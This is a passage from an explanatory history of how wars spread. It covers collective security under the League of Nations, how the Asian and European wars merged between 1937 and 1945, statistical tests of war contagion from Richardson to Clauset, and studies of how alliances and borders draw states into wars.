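Spain and Sweden had weaker motives to enter the war. Much of the Swedish court and army favoured Germany, but Sweden profited from selling it iron ore. Spain's army was weak and busy in Morocco, and its exporters were prospering. None of the six neutrals had a military alliance with a belligerent.

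### Problems with the six processes

Opportunity and territorial rivalry are hard to separate. Italy is the standard example of a state with territorial claims, but it waited nine months and took the best offer, as an opportunist would. It also demanded land well beyond the areas where Italians lived. A scholar could therefore count Italy as evidence for either process.

Vasquez's book, as Wolford notes, surveys every pair of states in which at least one declared war. Working in pairs hides decisions that governments made about whole coalitions. In the Treaty of London, Italy promised to fight alongside Britain, France and Russia "against all their enemies". It declared war on Austria-Hungary in May 1915, on the Ottoman Empire in August, and on Germany a year after that. With the last two declarations, Italy was largely keeping that promise late, although in a list of pairs all three look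 like separate decisions with separate causes.

The most serious limit is that Vasquez drew the six processes from the First World War and has not tested them on other wars. Wolford fairly calls the book an exercise in the logic of discovery, meaning that it identifies facts that later theories will have to explain. An independent test would have to classify states' motives before looking at what they did, and use wars in which the weakest great power did not also hold most of the land its neighbours wanted.

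## Collective security and the merging of regional wars, 1919 to 1945

After 1918 many people blamed alliances and secret treaties for spreading the First World War. Woodrow Wilson and others wanted to replace them with collective security, under which all members promise to act against any member that attacks another. This went further than the nineteenth-century Concert, which had bound its members only to meet and talk. The idea dates from 1914, although Stromberg notes in *Collective Security* that the name came into use only in the 1930s. Lagon explains in *The Illusions of Collective Security* that allies prepare against an outside threat, while members of a collective security system prepare against one another and so cannot know in advance whom they will have to fight.

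### What the Covenant asked of members

The League of Nations began in January 1920. In Article 10 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. The League's Council, a small body led by the great powers, would only advise them on how to do it. The U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* prints the article with notes on what became of the promise.

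Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, a member that went to war without following the League's procedure for disputes committed an act of war against all the others. They had to cut off trade, finance and travel with the offending member immediately. Their military duty was weaker, since the Council would only recommend what forces each government should contribute.

The League of Nations' procedure for settling disputes allowed war in some cases. A member had to take a serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, and then wait three months after the verdict before fighting. If everyone on the Council except the parties agreed on a report, no member could attack a state that complied with it. If they disagreed, each member could act as it thought right.

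The drafters also tried to prevent secret treaties and treaties that conflicted with the Covenant. Under Article 18, no new treaty was binding until the League had registered it, and the League would then publish it. A secret bargain like the one that brought Italy into the war in 1915 would therefore have had no force. Article 20 cancelled any promises between members that conflicted with the Covenant. But Article 21 exempted "regional understandings" for keeping the peace, and alliances soon returned. France made treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia, while Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and Romania formed the Little Entente, mainly against Hungary. These states evidently did not think the League's collective guarantee could replace alliances.

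League members were already loosening Article 16 in 1921, when the Assembly resolved that each should decide for itself whether another had broken the Covenant. The United States, the world's largest economy, never joined because its Senate would not approve the peace treaty. Germany joined in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934. According to the State Department's list, the other great powers were all members at once for only six months, from September 1934 to March 1935, and Germany and Japan had already given notice that they were leaving.

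### Manchuria and Ethiopia

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese, and began to occupy the region. China appealed to the League, which sent a commission under Lord Lytton that did not report until autumn 1932. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted the commission's findings against Japan, with only Japan voting no, and members agreed not to recognize the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. A month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League.

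No League member cut off trade with Japan. Neither Japan nor China had declared war, which gave governments an excuse to say that Article 16 did not apply. Kissinger (1994), in *Diplomacy*, points out that the League also had no machinery for imposing sanctions. Without the United States, which traded heavily with Japan, sanctions might have achieved little.

The League acted much faster when Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Within four days members of the Council had found that Italy had broken the Covenant. In November about fifty states stopped lending to Italy, buying its goods and selling it arms. But they went on selling it oil, which its army depended on, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Mussolini, the Italian dictator, reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week.

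Britain and France held back because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. Britain's naval chiefs also feared that a war with Italy would destroy ships they might need against Japan. In December the British and French foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Italy much of Ethiopia. The plan leaked, and the public outcry forced the British minister to resign. Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, and League members lifted their sanctions in July. Germany had meanwhile used the quarrel to move troops into the Rhineland, which the peace treaty had demilitarized. By the autumn Italy was aligning itself with Germany. It might have done so in any case, but the sanctions had angered it without stopping the conquest.

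### Does a promise by all prevent wars or widen them?

Charles and Clifford Kupchan made one of the best-known modern cases for collective security in *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991). They argue mainly that it deters attack better than the balance of power does. Under the balance of power, an attacker expects to face a coalition only about as strong as itself, but if every state has promised to resist, it expects to face nearly all of them and should see that it cannot win.

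The example of A and B from the start of this history roughly shows what such a promise requires. A has 4 units of strength and B has 6. B will attack if war is worth more to it than the 45 it already holds. Suppose eight other states, with 2 units each, have promised to defend A. If all eight fight, B's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 6/26, or 0.23. After subtracting the cost of 8, war is worth only 15 to B, so B does not attack.

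Each of the eight members decides for itself, however, and has less reason to fight when more of the others keep the promise. Suppose a member values A's victory at 100 and would lose 22 by fighting. If the other seven are already in the war, its help raises A's chance of winning from 18/24 to 20/26, a gain worth less than 2, so it will fight only if it would lose more than about 20 by breaking its promise. If none of the others fights, its help raises A's chance from 0.4 to 0.5, a gain worth 10, so it will fight if it would lose more than 12 by breaking its promise.

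If B expects the eight to fight, it does not attack. If B expects them to stay out and is right, A fights alone, as Ethiopia did. If B is wrong, the war grows from two states to ten. One firm promise may deter an attacker more than eight doubtful ones. In this example, a single state that was certain to fight would be enough to deter B, because even odds would make war worth only 42.

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (1994) gives nine reasons for states to doubt that others will keep a promise of collective security. He argues that it can be hard to tell who the aggressor is, and that states are reluctant to fight their friends. (He doubts that the United States would ever use force against Britain or Israel.) Even if they agree to act, members will try to push the burden onto one another, and a coalition that cannot plan against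 a known enemy will be slow to assemble. Democracies in particular want to debate each war before they enter it. A state that relied on collective security and neglected its own defences would be in deep trouble if the system failed.

One of the nine reasons is that collective security "effectively transforms every local conflict into an international conflict". Governments usually want to contain a distant war, as western governments did in Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, but collective security requires them to join it. Richard Betts had made a similar argument in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?* (1992). Lagon quotes Betts' explanation that the idea keeps its appeal because people turn to it "more by default than by its own merits" when acting alone seems illegitimate and alliances seem to have no enemy.

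These two criticisms can't both be true of the same war, since a promise that nobody keeps will not widen it. The League's record supports the first. Mearsheimer counts six serious tests in the 1930s, including Manchuria, Ethiopia and the Rhineland, and finds that the League failed them all. No other member went to war because of the Covenant in any of the six.

The League came closest to widening a war in the last of these tests. The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, and two weeks later the League expelled it and asked members to help the Finns. Britain and France, already at war with Germany, used this request to justify a plan to send troops across Norway and Sweden, which would also have let them seize the Swedish iron mines that supplied Germany. Finland made peace in March 1940, before any troops had sailed. If the troops had arrived, Britain and France might have gone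 to war with the Soviet Union as well.

Hardly anyone now defends collective security in its pure form. Mearsheimer notes that the Kupchans themselves, after setting out its strengths and flaws, recommended a concert of great powers for Europe. They regard a concert as a milder version of collective security. Mearsheimer disagrees, arguing that the members of a concert follow their own interests and the balance of power. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, defend international institutions against Mearsheimer but do not adopt what the Kupchans call "ideal" collective security.

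### Korea and Kuwait

The United Nations, which replaced the League after 1945, gave its Security Council more power to order military action than the League had, but let any of five great powers veto such action. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and so could not use its veto. The Council recommended that members help South Korea, and sixteen countries sent combat troops.

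American Foreign Relations' encyclopedia article *Collective Security* reports that many people first hailed the Korean War as a success for collective security. But the force was largely American and had an American commander, and the 1953 armistice left the border close to where it had been. The war also partly supports the fear that collective security would widen wars. The promise to defend South Korea brought in the first group of states, and their later advance into the North brought in China.

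Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in February 1991 with the Security Council's approval. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Trouble with Collective Security* (1995), this success was one of the main reasons for the revival of collective security as an idea. The war also stayed limited, and no other state fought on Iraq's side. Iraq fired missiles at Israel, hoping it would strike back and drive the Arab states out of the coalition, but the United States persuaded Israel to hold off.

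Mearsheimer calls Iraq an unusual case. Lagon denies that it was collective security, because the United States assembled its own coalition from NATO members and regional powers and used the United Nations as a forum. Hendrickson (1993), in *The Ethics of Collective Security*, adds that smaller states may join such a coalition only to avoid offending its leader. These objections seem right about motives, since Kuwait would probably have waited much longer for help if it had depended on every member's sense of duty.

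Both attackers were also fairly weak, and no great power openly fought for them at the start. Kissinger observes that collective security has never defeated aggression by a major power. American Foreign Relations explains that it may never do so because the large states that would have to do most of the fighting have never committed themselves unconditionally. This difficulty still matters in Europe, where any collective security system would have to cope with Russia. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Case for Collective Security in Europe After the War in Ukraine* considers the principle as an alternative to the balance of power.

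### From a war in China to a war in Europe, 1937 to 1939

By the late 1930s few people expected the League to stop a great power. Japan was fighting in China, and Germany was preparing to fight in Europe. The two wars began separately, with different causes, and merged over about four years.

| Date | Step | Did a commitment require it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1937 | Japan and China go to war | No | Neither would back down after a local clash |
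| May 1939 | The Soviet Union fights Japan in Mongolia | Yes, a treaty of 1936 | To protect Mongolia and its own frontier |
| 3 September 1939 | Britain and France declare war on Germany | Yes | Their promises to Poland |
| 17 September 1939 | The Soviet Union invades Poland | No | Opportunity |
| 10 June 1940 | Italy declares war on France and Britain | Yes, but Italy had ignored it for nine months | Opportunity |
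| 22 June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union | No, and a treaty forbade it | Conquest |
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks the United States and Britain | No | Oil, and the belief that both would fight |
| 11 December 1941 | Germany and Italy declare war on the United States | Not under the Tripartite Pact | To keep Japan in the war and attack American shipping |
| August 1945 | The Soviet Union attacks Japan | Yes, a promise to its allies, though another treaty forbade it | Territory |

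The war in China began with a clash near Beijing on 7 July 1937 and had spread to Shanghai by August. League members had obligations to China under the Covenant. The United States, Britain and others had promised in a 1922 treaty to respect China's independence, but the treaty required them only to consult each other. The League condemned Japan and left each member to decide what help to give. Signatories of the 1922 treaty met in Brussels in November and agreed on nothing useful. The Soviet Union, which wanted to keep the Japanese army busy, sold China aircraft and sent pilots to fly them, but officially stayed out of the war.

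Soviet and Japanese troops fought in 1939 on the disputed border between Mongolia and Japanese-held Manchuria. The Soviet Union had promised in 1936 to defend Mongolia and kept its word. Japanese officers in the field, who often acted without Tokyo's approval, let a border skirmish grow into a battle with tens of thousands of casualties. In late August a Soviet offensive destroyed most of a Japanese division.

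The battle of Khalkhin Gol, fought between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1939, was the first real chance for the Asian and European conflicts to merge. Japan and Germany had been partners against the Soviet Union since 1936, and Japanese generals wanted a full alliance against it. But on 23 August, with the battle still going on, Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union, because Hitler wanted to invade Poland without Soviet interference. The pact shocked the Japanese government, which resigned. Japan and the Soviet Union agreed on a ceasefire in mid-September, and Soviet troops invaded Poland the day after it took effect.

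Britain guaranteed Poland's independence on 31 March 1939, two weeks after Germany occupied what was left of the Czech lands. It promised Poland all the help it could give if Germany threatened that independence and the Poles decided to fight. France, which already had an alliance with Poland, joined in the promise. Britain rarely left so much of a decision about war to another government. The guarantee was public and fairly clear, which ought to have made it a good deterrent.

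On 25 August 1939 Britain turned its guarantee to Poland into a formal treaty, and on the same day Italy told Germany that it was not ready to fight. Hitler responded by calling off the attack planned for the next morning, then ordered it again for 1 September. He still doubted that Britain and France would do much for Poland. They had let him take part of Czechoslovakia the year before, although France had a treaty with the Czechs. They also had no way of getting an army to Poland, and his pact with the Soviet Union had ruled out help from the only power that could.

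Britain and France declared war on 3 September. This was the step in the sequence most clearly required by a commitment, and it matches the case in which B wrongly expects the promise to fail. Britain had no duty to declare war on the Soviet Union when it took eastern Poland two weeks later, because a secret protocol to Britain's treaty with Poland limited the promise to an attack by Germany.

### Italy and the Tripartite Pact, 1940

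Under the Pact of Steel, signed in May 1939, Italy had to join Germany in any war, whoever started it. This promise was much stronger than the one Italy had escaped in 1914, but Italy escaped it too. Mussolini said he could fight only if Germany first sent him supplies, and he deliberately asked for more than Germany could provide.

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940. Mussolini declared war on 10 June, four days before German troops entered Paris, because he thought the war was almost over and wanted a share of the spoils. Italy gained a small strip of French territory but then had to fight a long war with Britain. Its treaty with Germany had been the same in September 1939, when Italy stayed out of the war, so the treaty cannot explain why Italy joined in June 1940.

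France's defeat also linked the wars in Europe and Asia more closely than any treaty had. France and the Netherlands could no longer protect their colonies in South-East Asia, and Britain could spare little to defend its own. French Indochina lay on a supply route to China, and the Dutch East Indies had the oil Japan needed. In September 1940 Japan moved troops into northern Indochina.

Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact on 27 September 1940. Each promised to help the others if a power not yet in the European war or the war in China attacked one of them. Another article left their relations with the Soviet Union unchanged, so the promise could apply only to the United States. The three governments hoped that the prospect of fighting in two oceans would keep the Americans out of both wars. Japan kept a say, in secret letters signed at the same time, in whether an attack had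 taken place, so its promise was less firm than it looked.

The pact had nearly the opposite effect on American policy. The United States had been resisting Japan over China and helping Britain against Germany as separate matters. After the three governments announced their partnership, American leaders increasingly treated them as one enemy. In May 1941 President Roosevelt extended to China the military aid programme he had created mainly for Britain.

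### Why Japan did not attack the Soviet Union in 1941

On 13 April 1941 Japan and the Soviet Union each promised to stay neutral if a third country attacked the other. Germany invaded the Soviet Union ten weeks later. The Tripartite Pact did not oblige Japan to help Germany, because Germany was the attacker. Yōsuke Matsuoka, the foreign minister who had signed the neutrality pact, nevertheless wanted to break it at once and attack Siberia.

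The Japanese leadership decided on 2 July to wait, but it reinforced the army in Manchuria and planned to attack if the Soviet Union seemed close to collapse. By early August the Germans were advancing more slowly than Japan had hoped, and the Soviet Union had kept more troops in the east than expected. The Japanese army also remembered its defeat of 1939. The neutrality pact gave Japan a reason to stay out, but these preparations suggest that Japan was waiting for an opportunity and would have attacked despite the pact if victory had looked easy.

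### The oil embargo and Pearl Harbor

In late July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the East Indies. The United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile froze Japan's assets, and by August oil exports to Japan had stopped. Japan got about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had less than two years' supply in reserve. American leaders chose the embargo, which no treaty required, to restrain Japan without fighting, but they disagreed about how strict it should be.

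The embargo left Japan with two main choices. It could give up most of its gains in China in return for oil, which its army refused to consider, or seize the oil of the East Indies. Waiting would only make its position worse. The Japanese navy estimated that it had about 70 percent of American naval strength in 1941 but would have only about 30 percent by 1944. Japan therefore had a preventive motive like Germany's in 1914, with the added pressure of shrinking oil reserves.

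Japan might have seized the East Indies without going to war with the United States, which had no treaty obligation to defend British or Dutch colonies. American officers had held staff talks with the British, much as British officers had with the French before 1914, but Roosevelt did not assure the British ambassador of armed support until the first days of December. It is uncertain whether Congress would have gone to war over European colonies. Japanese naval planners assumed that it would, and they did not want to leave American forces in the Philippines, beside the sea route from the Indies to Japan.

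Japan therefore attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Malaya and the Philippines at almost the same time. In the earlier examples, a state that expects a third party to join its enemy is less likely to go to war. Japan had the same expectation but attacked the third party first. The prospect of a third party joining the war deters a state only if that state is willing to accept the existing peace, and Japan was unwilling to do so after the embargo.

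### Germany's declaration of war

Even after Pearl Harbor the two wars had not fully merged. On 8 December Roosevelt asked Congress to declare war on Japan alone. The Tripartite Pact did not oblige Germany to act, because Japan had attacked first, so Germany could have stayed out with the same excuse Japan had used in June.

Hitler declared war on the United States on 11 December, and Italy followed. In late November the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had promised the Japanese ambassador that Germany would join at once if Japan went to war with the Americans. Like the blank cheque of 1914, this promise went well beyond the existing treaty. It also reflected a decision Hitler had largely made already. American warships were escorting convoys and exchanging fire with German submarines in the Atlantic, so he thought war with the United States was coming anyway. He wanted his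 submarines to be free to attack American shipping. Above all, he wanted Japan to keep the Americans busy in the Pacific, and on 11 December Germany, Italy and Japan agreed that none of them would make a separate peace.

China, which had been fighting Japan for more than four years without a declaration of war, declared war on Japan, Germany and Italy on 9 December 1941. The Soviet Union and Japan stayed at peace because each was already fighting a major war elsewhere. About half of the American supplies sent to the Soviet Union crossed the Pacific to Vladivostok in Soviet-flagged ships, which Japan generally let through although the cargoes were going to an enemy of its ally Germany. In February 1945 the Soviet Union promised its allies that it would enter the war against Japan soon after Germany's defeat, in return for territory. It attacked in August, while its neutrality pact with Japan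 was still in force.

### How far commitments merged the wars

Standing commitments explain few of the steps that merged the wars in Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union defended Mongolia as it had promised, but the fighting did not spread. Italy stayed out of the war despite the Pact of Steel until it saw a chance of gain. Germany and Japan each went to war in 1941 though no treaty required it, and they did not coordinate against the Soviet Union or the United States. The main links between the wars were military and economic. Germany's victories left the colonies that Japan wanted vulnerable, and Japan's war in China made it dependent on oil that the United States controlled.

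The guarantee to Poland is the main exception, and counting steps understates its importance. Without it, Germany might have fought Poland alone in 1939. In that case, France would not have fallen in 1940, Italy would have had no beaten enemy to attack, and Japan would have faced better-defended colonies. But Britain gave the guarantee because it already feared that Germany meant to dominate Europe, so it might well have fought Germany a year or two later over something else. The guarantee probably had more effect on when the European war began, and over which country, than on whether it happened.

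The Tripartite Pact had its effect by shaping what other states expected. It never obliged anyone to fight, but it led American leaders to see Germany and Japan as a single problem. Japan likewise treated Britain and the United States as inseparable before they had promised each other anything in the Pacific. A researcher who coded only the treaties in force would record a tie between Germany and Japan that neither fully honoured, and would miss the American tie to Britain that Japan acted on when it attacked Pearl Harbor.

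## Do wars cause further wars? Tests against chance since the 1940s

Japan's war in China and Germany's war in Europe each helped cause further wars, but a few famous cases cannot show whether wars usually do this. Some wars would start close together by coincidence, so since the 1940s researchers have compared the dates of wars with what chance alone would produce.

### Richardson's test

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pioneer of weather forecasting, made the classic comparison. Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, used a list of wars compiled by the scholar Quincy Wright, with 299 outbreaks in the 432 years from 1500 to 1931. Richardson compared it with a Poisson process, a random process in which events arrive at a constant average rate and no event changes the chance of the next. If wars follow such a process, the probability of k outbreaks in a year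 is

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

Here m is the average number of outbreaks a year, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). On Wright's list m is 299/432, or 0.692. The probability of a year with no outbreak is e^(−0.692), or 0.5005, so 216.2 of the 432 years should have none. Multiplying 216.2 by 0.692 gives 149.7 years with one outbreak, and multiplying that by 0.692/2 gives 51.8 years with two.

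| Outbreaks in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | More than 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Years expected by chance | 216.2 | 149.7 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The fit is close. Richardson calculated that chance would produce differences at least this large about three times in ten. Deaths from horse kicks and the particles given off by radioactive material follow the same law. Richardson suggested that every year there are many occasions when a war might break out, each with the same small probability. A second list, of 63 smaller conflicts between 1820 and 1929, fitted just as well.

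If one outbreak made others much more likely in the same year, there would be more years with no outbreak than the formula gives, more with several, and fewer with exactly one. The table differs from the formula in this direction, with about seven more years with no outbreak, and 19 years with three or more where chance would give about 14. But the differences are too small to rule out coincidence. Richardson's result is therefore good evidence against strong contagion within a year, but little evidence for or against weak contagion.

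It also reveals little about slower effects. When Richardson grouped the years into longer periods, the formula still worked for periods of three years but failed for periods of 9 to 54 years. The 54 years from 1824 to 1877 had 54 outbreaks, while those from 1716 to 1769 had only 16. Yearly counts hide such differences, which Richardson compared to mincing meat until the fat and the lean no longer show. Contagion that lasted for decades could have caused these swings, but so could anything that made the whole world more or less peaceful for a generation.

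### Looking for contagion in pairs of states

Davis, Duncan and Siverson (1978), in *The Dynamics of Warfare*, broke the wars of 1816 to 1965 into pairs of opposing states, so the Second World War counted as many wars. They tried to separate contagion from heterogeneity, the possibility that some states or periods are more warlike than others to begin with. They divided contagion into addiction, in which fighting one war changes a state's own chance of fighting another, and infection, in which it changes the chances of other states.

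The pairs did not follow a Poisson process, and Davis and colleagues concluded that war was infectious. The time between outbreaks depended on the previous four intervals, which suggested that the effect lasted for a moderate time.

Counting pairs of states makes a result like this very likely. Between 28 July and 12 August 1914, eleven pairs went to war. At the average rate on Wright's list, eleven outbreaks would take about sixteen years. The study is therefore better evidence that wars expand than that they cause separate new wars. Like Vasquez's survey of pairs, it can also count one decision to join a coalition as several.

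Differences in how prone states are to war are hard to remove from such data. Houweling and Siccama (1981), in *War in the foreign policies of nations*, counted how many wars each state fought in three periods between 1816 and 1965. The last period, from 1920, covered 58 states, which took part in wars a total of 63 times. If all had been equally likely to fight, about 20 would have fought no wars and only one would have fought four or more. In fact, 28 fought none and five fought four or more. The negative binomial distribution, which allows for some states being more warlike than others, fitted much better.

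Houweling and Siccama warned that other assumptions, including addiction, lead to the same formula. Under addiction, each war a state fights makes its next war more likely. The totals can then be exactly the same as if some states had been warlike from the start, so counting each state's wars cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Great-power wars since 1495

Levy (1982), in *The Contagion of Great Power War Behavior, 1495-1975*, looked for contagion over a much longer period, using wars that involved the great powers of each age. The main result, reported in Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983), was that a new war was most likely to begin while another was under way, but this effect disappeared once the first war ended.

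The effect disappears when the first war ends, which suggests that something about the fighting itself leads to further wars. If wars clustered only because some periods are dangerous, the effect should often outlast the first war. Opportunity is a plausible explanation, since the Balkan League, for example, began its attack on the Ottoman Empire while the Ottomans were still at war with Italy. The evidence is not conclusive, because a peace settlement may end both a war and the tensions that made other wars likely.

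Levy and Morgan (1986), in *The War-Weariness Hypothesis*, tested whether war leaves those who fought it unwilling to fight again for some years, as some people have hoped. They found no support for this in wars between the great powers from 1500 to 1975, on any of several measures.

### The order of events

In *The Distribution of Wars over Time*, Mansfield (1988) compared the yearly number of wars involving great powers in Levy's data with Richardson's formula, the Poisson distribution, and could not reject it. Levy nevertheless found signs of contagion in the same data.

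Houweling and Kuné (1984), in *Do Outbreaks of War Follow a Poisson-Process?*, had already explained how this can happen. Richardson's method groups years by their number of outbreaks and ignores their order. If all 223 years without an outbreak on Wright's list had come first, followed by the 209 years with outbreaks, the sequence would clearly not be random, but Richardson's table would be the same.

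Houweling and Kuné therefore tested the dates on which wars broke out, called arrival times. In a Poisson process, these dates should be scattered over the whole period as if someone had picked each one at random. The actual dates were not, so Houweling and Kuné rejected the Poisson process.

Their argument about method is right, but their result is weaker than it looks. Their list included civil wars, and Mansfield points out that they could no longer reject a Poisson process when they left those out. Civil wars may simply have been more common at some times than at others. Even for the full list, the test showed only that outbreaks were not random in time, which a changing background rate can cause without contagion.

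### Clauset's return to Richardson

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset repeated Richardson's work with better data and modern statistics, first in 2018 and then in a book chapter. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in Correlates of War. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between outbreaks ranged from zero to 18 years. Clauset measured how far these gaps were from the pattern of a Poisson process, then simulated such a process many times. About 13 percent of the simulations fitted the pattern worse than the real wars did, so the Poisson process remained plausible. That figure was only slightly above the 10 percent at or below which Clauset usually rejects a model.

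Richardson had also argued that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the number of wars falls steadily with size but enormous ones remain possible. Clauset found that this pattern fits wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths well.

Large wars clustered in the early twentieth century. Ten of the wars that began between 1914 and 1939 were in the deadliest quarter of the list, compared with five in the next 64 years. But when Clauset assigned sizes to the wars at random, a run as violent as 1914–39 turned up in about 11 percent of the simulations. The relative peace since 1945 was even less unusual. It would have to last about another century before statistics alone could show that the risk had changed.

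With only 95 wars to analyse, a test that needs a hundred more years of data to detect a large fall in the number of big wars could easily miss moderate contagion. Opposite effects may also cancel out. Clauset suggests that wars became rarer in Europe after 1945 but more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, and that the two changes may be connected.

The statistician Nils Lid Hjort examined the same 95 wars in a 2018 reply published by the University of Oslo. He agreed that the gaps between outbreaks were close to what a Poisson process would give, but found a slightly better fit if the rate varied. He disagreed more about the size of wars, finding that the biggest ones became smaller after 1965. The probability that chance would produce such a difference was 0.007, but Hjort had chosen 1965 by searching for the date with the clearest change, so that figure overstates the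 evidence.

*Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,369 gaps between one conflict and the next in the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014. The conflicts included threats and shows of force that did not lead to war. If they had followed a Poisson process, very long gaps would have been rare. Instead, the gaps followed a power law, with many short ones and some that lasted decades. Two states were therefore most likely to clash again soon after a conflict, and became less likely to do so the longer they stayed at peace.

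Okamoto and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they put all states together. That is plausible, because combining many unrelated series of events tends to produce a Poisson pattern even when each series is far from random. Pooling pairs can mislead in the other direction too, since a mixture of quarrelsome and peaceful pairs would also produce many short gaps and a few long ones. In their preprint, Okamoto and colleagues therefore test seven pairs separately, including India and Pakistan. A power law was plausible for all seven, but they could rule out the Poisson alternative for only three. Even where the finding holds, it concerns old enemies fighting again, not war spreading to other states.

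### What counts as a new war

All these results depend on what the researcher counts as a war. Correlates of War lists the Second World War as a single outbreak in 1939, with 16.6 million battle deaths. It lists the war in China that began in 1937 and the Soviet attack on Finland as separate wars, but counts Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as part of the Second World War. A test on outbreaks leaves out every state that joins a war already on the list, so it cannot detect the spread of an existing war.

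So wars can break out at random and still spread. Suppose wars between two states begin at random, once every two years on average, and half of them then draw in three more states each. Over 200 years there would be about 100 wars, with 200 original belligerents and 150 joiners. The outbreaks would pass Richardson's test, although three in every seven states that fought had entered through contagion. The real figures are fairly similar. Liebel counts 26 wars out of 95 that expanded, and Shirkey's data include 99 later entries, about one for every war.

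Richardson partly avoided this problem by splitting four of the largest wars on Wright's list into parts and counting the First World War as five, though he did so to make the wars less unequal in size. Only four years on the list have four outbreaks, and two of them are 1618 and 1914, when the Thirty Years War and the First World War began. Some of the bunching in his table therefore comes from the expansion of individual wars.

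Whether a list counts a war once or once for each pair of states matters even more. One list that Mansfield used divides Prussia's war of 1866 into eight pairs, which Mansfield merged into one war to match the other lists. At Richardson's average rate, a year with one outbreak is ordinary, but a year with eight would come less than once in a million years.

The same difficulty affects the latest figures. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its data begin in 1946. According to WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*, Israel fought Iran and also fought in Syria and Yemen, while the United States and Britain fought Yemen's Houthi movement. Pakistan fought both India and Afghanistan. Merging the conflicts that shared a party or a battlefield would reduce the count from eight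 to four.

When a list counts a war and all its joiners as one event, the war's spread to other states can appear only in its size. Research on war size has not isolated the effect of this spread either. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2026) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how some wars become so large. They found that large wars grow mainly through rises in the intensity of fighting, and that models without such rises do not produce wars as large as the real ones. But yearly deaths rise both when new states join and when the original belligerents fight harder, and they did not separate the two.

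To test the spread of a war directly, researchers have to start with the states initially outside it. They can then compare those that joined with those that stayed out, for example by their alliances and borders.

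## What alliances and borders do to the spread of war: studies since 1980

Around 1980, researchers began to study the states outside a war instead of the dates when wars broke out. In the best-known of these studies, Siverson and Starr found that warring neighbours and warring allies both draw states into war. They analysed the years from 1816 to 1965 somewhat like a medical trial, with a neighbour or ally at war as the "treatment" and states with neither as the baseline.

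Governments choose their allies, and a state often signs a treaty with a partner it would want to help anyway, so some of the apparent effect of alliances comes from the interests behind them. Borders are a better test because states rarely choose them, though neighbours also have more to quarrel about. The world wars make the effect of borders harder to measure. Once most of Europe was fighting, almost every state there had a neighbour at war, including the six that stayed neutral throughout 1914–18.

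### When states join, and on which side

Slightly over 15 percent of military disputes between states, a category that includes threats and shows of force, spread beyond the original parties. For wars alone, Liebel puts the figure at 27 percent.

Melin and Koch (2010), in *Jumping into the Fray*, studied how soon disputes expand to other states. They asked whether disputes expand because the initiator misjudged who would join, or because it expected others to join and went ahead anyway. Disputes expanded sooner where there were visible warning signs, such as alliances and powerful outsiders. An initiator could have seen these signs in advance, so Melin and Koch concluded that resolve, the willingness to go ahead anyway, was the more common reason.

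That conclusion is open to doubt, because a government can know about a treaty and not believe it will be honored, as Hitler did with Britain's guarantee to Poland. In these data he would look like a resolved initiator.

In *When and Whom to Join* (2013), Joyce, Ghosn and Bayer studied when outside states join disputes and which side they take, using disputes from 1816 to 2001. Their model estimated, at each moment in a dispute, an outsider's chance of joining the initiator and its chance of joining the target separately. They warn that models which ignore the side can mislead. If an alliance with the target raised a state's chance of joining the target from 2 to 5 percent and cut its chance of joining the initiator from 4 to 1 percent, its total chance of joining would stay at 6 percent, and a model that ignored the side would show no effect from the alliance.

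The main sample consisted of outside states that were major powers or were close to the dispute, about 40 percent of all possible cases. In the other 60 percent, outsiders joined only 54 times, 24 on the initiator's side and 30 on the target's. Most joiners were therefore neighbours or major powers, as one would expect if states join mainly where they can affect the result.

### Are alliances necessary for large wars?

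Vasquez and Rundlett (2016), in *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars*, argued that without alliances no war would have more than two parties, and called alliances a "virtual necessary condition" for larger wars. They compared 35 multiparty wars with 55 two-party wars between 1816 and 2007. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of the article, *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?*, alliances preceded 91 percent of the multiparty wars and 58 percent of the two-party ones. Rivalries, meaning pairs of states with at least three earlier military disputes, preceded two-thirds of the multiparty wars. About 60 percent of the states in those wars shared a border with another participant.

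Those percentages equal 32 wars with a prior alliance in each group. Half of the 64 wars with a prior alliance had more than two parties, compared with three of the 26 without one. This large difference may overstate the effect of alliances, because a war with more participants is more likely to include a state with an alliance by chance alone.

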